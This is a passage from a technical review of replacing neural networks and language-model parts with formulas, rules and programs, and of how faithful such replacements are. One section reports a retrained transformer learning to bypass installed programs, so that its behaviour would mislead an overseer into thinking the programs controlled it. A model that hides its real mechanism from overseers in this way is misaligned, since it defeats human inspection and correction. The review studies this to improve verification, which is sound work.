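The same smoothness caused a failure on the rotating cylinder. The network reduced drag by 8.7 per cent, but the polynomial managed only 3.7 per cent. The network had learned to rotate the cylinder at full strength in one direction or the other, with only a thin band of states in between where it did little. Polynomials are bad at sudden jumps. For inputs between −1 and 1, the cubic that best fits a jump from −1 to 1 at x = 0 is:

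2.81x − 2.19x³

At x = 0.1, this formula gives 0.28 when the output should be 1. Zolman and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the polynomial exceed the permitted range and then cutting off the excess, which makes the switch steeper. The polynomial still acted too weakly over too wide a band.

The polynomial also drifted, much as the Lunar Lander rules did. Zolman and colleagues fitted it mostly to states inside a loop traced by the network's runs in the learned model. In the full fluid simulation, both policies left the loop. The polynomial reached states where its coefficients were poorly determined, and then had difficulty returning. Zolman and colleagues suggest that sampling states differently could help. A decision tree can represent a jump with a single branch, but it needs many to follow a curved boundary like this one.

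### Policies as Prolog rules

Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. Garrido-Merchán's main test for Prolog policies was a small grid with two rooms, where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent can reach 16,944 states, few enough to query the network in every one. The method then builds an ordered list of rules, at each stage adding the rule that best combines covering many of the remaining states with matching the network's actions in them. The program acts on the first rule that applies. One finished program begins like this:

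1. If there is a clear path to the goal, follow it.
2. If you are standing on the key, the door is closed and the goal is in the other room, pick up the key.
3. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
4. If you are next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.
5. If you are carrying the key, go to the door.

A second stage edits the rules to increase the reward. Because the grid is small, the method can calculate a program's exact expected reward by solving a system of linear equations, and it keeps an edit only if that reward rises. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks until they were good at the task and stopped training another 15 early. The results in the table are averages of the middle half of the runs. Disagreement is the share of the teacher's steps where the program would act differently, with earlier steps counting slightly more.

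| | Well-trained networks | Networks stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward before edits | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| Expected reward after edits | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Disagreement before edits | 5% | 29% |
| Disagreement after edits | 5% | 32% |

The best possible reward is 0.8122. All the programs from well-trained networks achieved it without edits. Of the other 15, 14 achieved it after at most two edits each, though the paper's abstract reports that all of them did. Those 14 programs are optimal, but their choices differed from those of their teacher networks about a third of the time, so they are poor evidence of how those networks behave.

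Garrido-Merchán also asked Claude to repair three of the unedited programs. Claude noticed that the rule for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition, which left the agent stuck beside the door without the key. Claude wrote four edits, and the exact calculation confirmed that each one raised the reward. All three programs became optimal. A random search had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per program to achieve the same result.

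The paper's formal guarantees are about reward and not safety. One of them limits how much reward a program can lose compared with its teacher:

loss ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest reward or penalty for one step, ε is the disagreement, and γ is the discount factor. With R = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 990, which is useless when the best possible total is below 1. A sharper version weights each disagreement by its actual effect on the total reward. For the well-trained networks it gives 0.073, exactly the true difference in reward. But it requires the program's exact value in every state, and anyone who can calculate that could calculate both rewards and subtract. The sharper version is more useful for finding the states where the difference arises.

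On a similar task with grids of several sizes, Garrido-Merchán fitted rules on 8×8 grids and tested them on 16×16 grids. The Prolog programs, with about nine rules each, scored 0.988, slightly above the networks' 0.978. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero, because a rule about column 5 means something different on a larger grid. Trees that used the same inputs as the Prolog rules did nearly as well as the rules, so the benefit came from the inputs, not Prolog. These inputs include a hand-written routine that finds the shortest path to any object. The rules only choose the destination, so the program doesn't show how the network finds a path.

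The method did worse on tasks without objects or rooms. On cart-pole, a list of nine rules read like a textbook strategy of pushing toward the side where the pole is tipping. It agreed with the network in about 90 per cent of held-out states but scored about 210, against the network's 490. A list of about 34 rules scored 473. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing its tip up to a target height, a dozen rules came close to the network (−87 against −84). But averaged over all levels of detail, ordinary decision trees beat the rule lists on both tasks for all 15 networks.

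### Drones that send messages

The most ambitious verification attempt among these studies involves several policies at once. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies simulated drones that search a 20×20 grid for three fixed targets. The drones can see only two cells away, so they send each other messages from a learned vocabulary of 128 codes. The main tests used five drones and runs of up to 200 steps.

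Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions, without DAgger's step of running the copy. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of held-out decisions, compared with 78.2 per cent when the only inputs were the 14 raw observations. The increase came from adding hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. The networks' fixed vocabulary also raised agreement, since trees fitted to networks with continuous messages reached only about 85 per cent. Each tree has about 1,800 branches, too many to read in full, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people inspect small sections related to safety.

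They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. A model of all five drones would be too large, so they checked the drones in pairs and represented the other three with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for the ten pairs. They also simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs to check whether some of the results held for them too.

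| Property | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones get stuck | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| All drones stay in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not reported |
| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
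| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | Not reported |

The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety, which are the first five rows of the table. They failed the two in the last rows. One of the passes is hard to reconcile with a failure. Farooq and Iqbal count the trees as meeting a separate requirement, a chance of at least 70 per cent of capturing three targets. But there are only three targets, and they checked every property over the same 200 steps, so this appears to be the same event that had a probability of 43.8 per cent. The networks' figures also conflict, with a reported success rate of 73.8 per cent but 48.2 per cent in the later simulation.

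The safety results don't depend on the capture figures, but they are proofs about the model built from the trees. Farooq and Iqbal derive an upper limit for the networks by adding the disagreement rate for each step to the trees' probability. Over 200 steps with 2.1 per cent disagreement, this adds 4.2, which makes the limit uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulated runs, where their safety figures differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the figure for capturing all targets differed by 4.4. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occurred. Only 7 per cent occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68 per cent occurred in crowded areas, where messages matter most.

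The margin is thinner for larger teams. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the estimated chance of a collision is 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in the recorded statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. That alone exceeds the 1 per cent limit, so they are wrong to conclude that the total would still be well below it. They propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect would raise the verified figure for collisions from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent.

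## Can parts of a language model be replaced by formulas or programs?

Researchers have replaced individual components of small language models and have turned some tiny transformers into programs a few lines long. Nobody seems to have replaced a whole language model with formulas or programs.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, keeps 768 numbers per token. Each layer of a transformer updates these lists in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. A head weights each earlier token by how well it matches the current one, then adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current token's list. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network, updates each token's list separately.

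An MLP layer turns numbers into other numbers, so a set of formulas is the natural replacement. An attention head's weights amount to a rule about which tokens to attend to, such as "attend to the previous token", and a rule like this is easier to write as a program.

### From recurrent networks to Python

The 2024 method MIPS extracted Python programs from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. Michaud and colleagues first searched for the smallest network that performed a task perfectly. They then rewrote its weights in a simpler form that left its behaviour almost unchanged, and examined its hidden states.

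In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which were the digit to write down and the digit to carry. A small table listing the next cluster for every combination of current cluster and input digits could therefore describe the whole network. MIPS searched for short formulas that reproduced this table. The resulting program takes two input digits and the carry at each step. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

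The simplification step makes the programs easier to read. For example, the simplified program for adding the last five numbers in a list stores five numbers and adds them up. The unsimplified version starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixes its variables together, so few readers would guess its purpose.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed when it tried to write programs from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 are tasks that the networks learned but MIPS couldn't extract programs for. Some hidden states were too noisy to sort cleanly into clusters. Other networks stored continuous quantities, for example to track the most common number in a list. A table of clusters can't represent continuous quantities, which language models use throughout.

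### Formulas for MLP layers

Tan and colleagues used symbolic regression, which handles continuous quantities, on the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each MLP layer takes in 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression to handle, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They did this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to fit eight equations per layer to 6,000 samples. They also fitted equations to another model's arithmetic.

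They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and the original model scored 10.79. They tested each layer separately, then started with the layers whose replacement raised perplexity least. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.444 and let the model process 2.4 per cent more tokens per second. Replacing four raised perplexity by less than 3 points and speed by 9.8 per cent.

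Two controls help show where the loss comes from. One skips the MLP layer. The other compresses the layer's inputs and outputs but still runs the original MLP in between.

| Layers changed | Added perplexity with formulas | With compression only | With layers skipped | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
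| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

For up to three layers, the formulas and the compression alone reduce performance by almost the same amount, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the drop. With more layers, compression alone performs worse than the formulas, perhaps because distorted inputs disrupt the original MLPs but not the simpler formulas.

The formulas look less effective when compared with skipping the layer entirely. Removing the least important layer raises perplexity by only 0.565, so the formulas preserve about a fifth of what that layer contributes. Other layers are much harder to replace. In the second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to perplexity on validation text, while the formulas added 1,982.

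Using a smaller model is another way to gain speed. In Tan and colleagues' measurements, Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity (14.21) as the version with five replaced layers and is 14 per cent faster, although they report that versions with up to seven replaced layers offer the best available trade-offs between speed and perplexity among models of similar size. The equations are also hard to interpret, because each of their 32 inputs combines 1,536 numbers that have no obvious meaning themselves.

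### Programs for attention heads

A program that reads the text itself avoids this problem, because its inputs are words. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, where an attention head attended in sample sentences. They asked it for a Python function that would predict the head's attention weights from the text alone. They obtained one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total.

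They scored each program by how much its predicted attention weights overlapped with the head's real ones. The overlap is the sum of the smaller weight for each token divided by the sum of the larger weight for each token. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is (0.8 + 0) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. They then assigned each head the program in the collection that scored best. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, this was a program written for a different head.

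Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, measured on simple children's stories like those used to write the programs. The models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before until 30 to 40 per cent of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture almost all of the function of that share of heads.

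The control, which deleted the same heads instead of replacing them, doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than replacement until about a quarter of the heads had changed. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had changed. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and appear to contribute little. The evidence for the programs is stronger in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, where replacement raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested.

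These programs replace only the rule that determines which tokens a head attends to. The weights that determine what the head reads from those tokens, and what it writes to the current one, stay the same.

### Decompiling a whole transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates every part of a small transformer at once into RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In the version Huang and colleagues designed, *select* scores how well pairs of positions match, and *aggregate* uses those scores to average information across positions. Other operations replace the MLPs and turn the final result into scores for each possible next token.

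The translation is exact if fixed linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers. It creates a separate variable for every path that information can take. In the first layer, a head compares the current position with an earlier one, using either the token or the position number for each. That makes four combinations, so each head needs four *select* lines. Each head's output adds two more variables, so the next layer has more combinations. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, while one with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

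Huang and colleagues then simplify the program by removing pieces that hardly affect the output and, where possible, replacing the remaining tables of weights with simple named rules such as "the two tokens are equal". They had trained both of these networks to find the most common character in a string, and both programs shrank to three lines, which work out how often each character has appeared and output the most frequent.

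Another extracted program copies a string in which no character repeats. Given "cab", the program first labels each character with the one before it, so "a" gets the label "c". After writing "c", it finds the character labelled "c", which is "a", and writes that next. Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way, called induction heads, in real language models.

A program counts as a success if it makes the same predictions as the network at every position that matters on at least 90 per cent of random inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of 51 to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they found networks that did and extracted a program from each. They failed for the other three tasks. They also trained networks to recognise which symbols may come next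 in 17 artificial languages. Fourteen of these networks worked on longer inputs, and they successfully extracted programs from nine of those. They couldn't do so for the three networks that didn't work on longer inputs.

The pattern fits a conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. A network that has learned a patchwork of special cases has no short program to extract. But a failed extraction doesn't prove that a network is a patchwork. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but extraction failed for the three-level network because linear operations couldn't replace its normalisation.

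The 90 per cent threshold also allows a program's output to differ from its network's on up to one input in ten, so a proof about the program wouldn't automatically hold for the network. Each of these networks had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but they think a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

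### Networks built for extraction

Designers can make extraction easier by restricting a network before they train it. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, the Discrete Transformer. It appends each new result as a separate number, whereas an ordinary transformer adds every result to the same list of numbers, where the results overlap. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP normally reads two numbers and returns one. The choices of what to read start as blends of many options and gradually narrow to single selections during training.

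After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head always looks a fixed number of places back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. PySR finds a formula for each MLP. In one task, the network had to say whether the last two bits differed. With V₀ as the current bit and V₁ as the previous one, PySR found this formula for the MLP:

V₃ = 3.57(V₁ − 0.41)(V₀ − 0.41) − 0.61

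The network's output is −0.56V₃ plus small multiples of the two bits, V₀ and V₁. Multiplying this out and rounding gives V₀ + V₁ − 2V₀V₁, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also did well on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle, including one about an object in free fall. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operations can't express, such as recognising palindromes. The restrictions also limit what the network can compute. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

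A network can lose accuracy as it hardens during training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied this in Transformer Programs, an earlier design that the Discrete Transformer builds on. Partway through training, one network got 90.5 per cent of additions completely right, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16 per cent right.

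A program can also pass every test and still contain errors. One program that Lee and colleagues studied had to report how often each number appeared in a list. It was right on every test example, but an SMT solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted the 4s correctly but couldn't give 7 as an answer, because no training example had needed it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, and all five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

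Code isn't always easy to follow. Two programs for ranking numbers by frequency were each over 2,000 lines long. Lee and colleagues could trace how these programs reached particular wrong answers, but they couldn't work out either algorithm as a whole.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues restrict a model's connections instead of its operations. They train transformers on Python code and force most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they look for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still performs the task well. These circuits are about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

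One circuit with only 12 parts and 9 connections chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. An early MLP layer marks where the opening quote is and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to fail. When they tested the full model on long lists, it did fail.

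Circuits this small are well suited to extraction, but Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

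In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tested proposed programs against circuits derived from this work. Somani trained a small network to reproduce each circuit's decisions, then used a solver to compare the program with this network. One program for closing quotes agreed with every recorded example, but the solver found a disagreement on the input `! " !`, where the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double quote. The program's answer looks better, but the program is wrong as an explanation of the circuit. A program for counting brackets passed the same test.

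### Installing a program and proving facts about it

Somani's main experiment puts a program inside a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and proves facts about the circuit that contains it. The task is again to close a quotation. The circuit has to score the matching quotation mark above the other kind, and the proofs ignore every other token that the model might produce. Somani checks four properties over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quote:

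- **Equivalence:** the circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program.
- **Invariance:** changes to the text that shouldn't matter don't alter the choice.
- **Necessity:** removing any one of the circuit's connections changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final list shifts by up to 0.01.

The last property covers infinitely many shifts, but it is simple to test. The circuit's preference for one quotation mark over the other is a weighted sum of the final numbers. If each number shifts by at most ε, the preference can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if there are two weights, 3 and −2, and the preference is 0.1, the choice stays the same as long as each number shifts by less than 0.1/5 = 0.02.

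Standard transformers are hard for solvers to handle because attention multiplies unknown quantities together and normalisation divides by a square root. Somani therefore trained a variant of GPT-2 with simpler operations, then removed all 25 normalisation steps through further training. Removing them barely affected how well the model predicted text.

#### Looking for a small circuit

Somani first looked for circuits already in the model that handle two tasks: closing quotes, and closing square and curly brackets. Both tasks consist of finding the opening symbol and copying its type. In each round, Somani chose circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on new ones.

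| Round | Prompts used to choose | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | All correct | 247 of 256 |
| 2 | 512 | All correct | 255 of 256 |
| 3 | 768 | 511 of 512 | All 512 correct |

The bracket circuit was exact in the third round only because it had grown to 340 connections and included all of the model's 144 attention heads, while the quote circuit had 17 connections. Both tasks need the same simple algorithm, so the difference must come from how training happened to spread each behaviour through the network. A task that can be described briefly therefore may not have a small circuit to replace.

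#### The model routes around the program

Somani next replaced attention heads with programs that compute attention patterns from only the tokens and their positions. Installing a program usually disrupts the model's behavior, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the model to restore normal behavior.

In a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters, this restored the right behaviour, but the model had learned to bypass the program and no longer needed it to produce normal-looking outputs. Somani then changed the training to penalise the model for doing well without the program, but the mechanism moved to another head. The circuits passed all four checks only after Somani made the penalty stricter and used a program for that head too.

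At GPT-2's size, even the stricter penalty failed to make the retrained model rely on its two installed programs. The model closed every quotation correctly, but it made the same choices with both programs switched off. An overseer who looked only at its behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the programs controlled those choices.

Somani then tested the model as it was before any programs or retraining. With the two original heads switched off, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. The model therefore already had a backup route, and retraining extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

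#### Calibration that can't create a bypass

Somani solved this by freezing every parameter outside the program heads and adjusting only numbers that affect those heads' output, rather than retraining the whole model. When the heads are off, these numbers have no effect, so the model must behave exactly as it did before this calibration and still gets 1,256 prompts right. Calibration therefore can't create a new bypass, but it leaves the old one in place.

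Before calibration, the model with the programs installed made 23 mistakes. Adjusting two numbers, one to scale each program head's output, corrected them all. Somani kept a version that also adjusts what the heads read and write, because its perplexity was slightly lower than that of the two-number version. The kept version's perplexity was 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the programs were installed.

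One of the two program heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the input tokens to the first MLP layer, then to the remaining program head, then to the scores for the two quotation marks. It resembles the circuit for closing strings that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse model.

All four properties hold on all 1,280 prompts. Removing any of the three connections makes the circuit wrong on 640 of them, which is every prompt with one kind of quote. The smallest shift that could change a choice is about 0.015, above the required 0.01. All the checks together took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier method needed about eight minutes just to set up the problem for one prompt. The new method is fast because the program fixes where to look for each prompt, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver has nothing to search for.

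The proof of equivalence therefore amounts to checking each of 1,280 prompts. Somani used the same prompts to choose and calibrate the programs, and makes no claim about other text. A solver found a very short artificial input, not among those prompts, that the circuit gets wrong. Somani hasn't yet built a matching circuit for brackets at this size.

The proof also concerns a rebuilt model. Somani had changed its basic operations, removed its normalisation, installed a program and calibrated it, so the result doesn't show how the original model closed quotations. The backup route also remains, so if an overseer edited the program to make the model close quotations differently, that route might keep producing the old answer.

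## What does the formula lose, and how does the loss grow with size?

Researchers commonly measure the loss from replacing a network with a formula in three ways, and a formula can do well by one measure and badly by another. The error is the average gap between the outputs of the formula and the network, with each gap usually squared before averaging. The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two lead to the same decision. Task performance is how well the whole system works with the formula in place.

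### Why the measures disagree

Tan and colleagues fitted short formulas to networks that classify records, with each formula approximating the network only near one record. Two of the formulas had the same mean squared error in the predicted probability, 0.05, but the one for a record in a credit dataset gave the same decision as the network for only 5 per cent of nearby inputs, while the one for a record in a breast cancer dataset agreed on all of them. An error changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold, usually 50 per cent. The credit network's probabilities near that record were probably close to the threshold, where small errors can change the decision.

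The agreement rate counts all decisions equally, although some matter far more than others. This is why a list of rules in Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole tests could choose the same action as the network in about 90 per cent of states and still get less than half the network's score.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions (an R² of 0.92). Against the true costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the formula's was 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the true costs had an R² of 0.78.

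A rough calculation, which assumes that the predictions vary about as much as the costs do, shows how this can happen. The network missed 13 per cent of the variation in costs, and the formula missed 8 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would add up to 21 per cent, and the formula's R² would be 0.79. If they were perfectly correlated, they would add up to (√0.13 + √0.08)², or 41 per cent, and R² would fall to 0.59. The actual result lies between the two, so the formula's errors must have tended to reinforce the network's.

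An average can also hide a bad region, because the overall error is a weighted sum:

overall error = sum over regions of (share of inputs in the region × average error there)

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 places where the network was almost undecided and fitted a simple model around each. The squared error averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 units of the chosen place. The test points followed a bell curve that puts only about 4 per cent of them that close, so this central region contributed less than a tenth of the overall error, although the simple model was supposed to describe it.

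A surrogate that matches a network's outputs may still depend on the inputs differently. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. It found that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms implied matching attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level where people will use it.

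### What a sample can establish

Suppose a formula and a network agree on all of 10,000 independent inputs. If their true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The test therefore bounds the rate below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows up to about 300 disagreements per million decisions. In general, n comparisons with no disagreements bound the rate at about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about three million comparisons.

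The calculation assumes that nobody used the same inputs to choose the formula. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which consecutive states from a few long runs are not.

Above all, the bound applies only to inputs from the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the formula is wrong throughout a region that contains 0.03 per cent of the test inputs. If the system later spends a tenth of its time in that region, the formula will be wrong a tenth of the time. A policy can steer the system into such a region through its own actions, as the copies of the Lunar Lander network did.

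Sampling more widely helps only if the extra inputs are realistic. Burger generated inputs by adding random noise to census records, and about 73 per cent of the resulting records were physically impossible. Most people in the data have no capital gains and no capital losses, so symmetrical noise makes each of these figures negative about half the time, and at least one of them negative about three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between the figures did no better. When a surrogate is tested on such records, much of its score comes from cases that can't occur.

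Agreement on every input is a much stronger claim than agreement on a sample. A computer can quickly check whether two decision trees agree on every input by comparing their leaves. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that deciding whether a single tree always matches an ensemble, a group of trees whose outputs are combined, is NP-hard.

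### Where the loss comes from

Smooth formulas blur abrupt switches, as the polynomial policy for the rotating cylinder did. When a function jumps from −1 to 1 in the middle of its range, the best cubic has a mean squared error of 0.14, and the best polynomial of degree seven has 0.07. The average error keeps shrinking slowly as the degree rises, but the worst error stays at about 1 or more because a continuous formula has nearly the same value just before and just after the jump.

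Networks can also spread one function over several components. Suppose one component computes x + sin 20x, another computes x − sin 20x, and the network adds the results. The network computes 2x, which is simpler than what either component computes. If separate short formulas capture the two waves imperfectly, the waves no longer cancel, which leaves an error in the sum. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may split a single relationship this way unless its design gives each component a distinct role.

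Another loss comes from compressing the inputs before fitting, which caused nearly all the loss in most of the Qwen layers that Tan and colleagues replaced. The directions in which the data vary most may not be the ones that affect the output. If one input has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1, but the output depends only on the second, dropping the second input preserves 99 per cent of the variation and removes all the useful information.

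A formula can't copy behaviour that never appears in the sample. The sample for each Qwen layer had 6,000 inputs. If a network does something unusual on one input in 100,000, a sample of that size has a 94 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

Decision trees are especially short of rare examples because every split divides the data. A full tree with 20 levels of splits has about a million leaves, so even ten million examples provide only about ten per leaf on average. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) notes that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set grows exponentially with the tree's depth. The teacher can label extra inputs, but someone still has to find inputs that reach each leaf.

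### Making the network easier to copy

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, blame much of the loss on a mismatch in complexity. Ordinary networks learn accurate but irregular functions, with outputs that change sharply between nearby inputs, while symbolic regression favours short and usually smooth formulas. Their remedy is to smooth the network during training by adding a penalty:

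training loss = mean squared error + λ × average squared slope

The slope measures how fast the output changes with the inputs, and a larger λ makes the network smoother. This version applies the penalty at the training points. A second version penalises large weights in each layer, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere.

Across 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each, the first version raised the formulas' average R² by 0.053 and the second by 0.036. The first version raised R² from 0.11 to 0.33 on data about football players but only from 0.9090 to 0.9105 on data from a power plant. The median gain was about 0.03, and three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain. Even after the improvement, the formulas explained less than half the variation in 14 of the 20 datasets.

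These scores compare the formulas with the true values, so they don't show how closely each formula matched its network. Smoothing can also stop a network from fitting noise, which could improve the formulas even if the mismatch weren't the main problem. Dhar and colleagues' main experiment used a basic search with four arithmetic operators and ten generations. They found a similar pattern with PySR, but on only one dataset.

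The remedy can also make the network less accurate. In the California house price example that Dhar and colleagues give as a good balance, it reduced the network's average slope from 35 to 0.39, but R² fell from 0.77 to 0.56. An overseer who wants the formula to describe the network in use would have to use the smoother, less accurate network.

### Good copies that fail on new data

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly on data like its training data but diverge from it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine which tokens the second layer's attention head attends to, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

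With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues found that simplification preserved coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original used on new arrangements. The compression discarded these details because they accounted for little of the variation in the data.

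Larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code showed a similar gap. It was widest on tasks that need a precise rule, such as repeating a name used earlier. Simplifying one attention head that helps with such copying reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and as little as 61 per cent on other programming languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

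Later work found related problems in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also worked on another, using variants of four tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. One task was to recall which object was in which box. A circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth (a score of 1 means matching the full model).

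A high score doesn't show that a circuit captures a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from a mixture of arithmetic questions and questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, but circuits found separately for each task scored near or below zero on the other task's questions. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily have mistaken two mechanisms for one.

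*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for a similar failure in sparse autoencoders and related tools, which approximate a network's internal numbers as combinations of a few learned directions. New kinds of input can make the network use different directions, and Lim and colleagues prove that the extra error grows with the square of the mismatch. In a toy network, the error rose steadily as they shifted the inputs further from the training data.

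The repair rotates the old directions towards the new ones and then refits them, using about 2,000 unlabelled examples. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, it cut the damage to GPT-2 small's predictions from 0.047 to 0.0014. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the damage fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. Rotation alone removed the geometric mismatch in GPT-2 but made the tool worse at identifying which features drive the output, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

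### How size grows with the number of inputs

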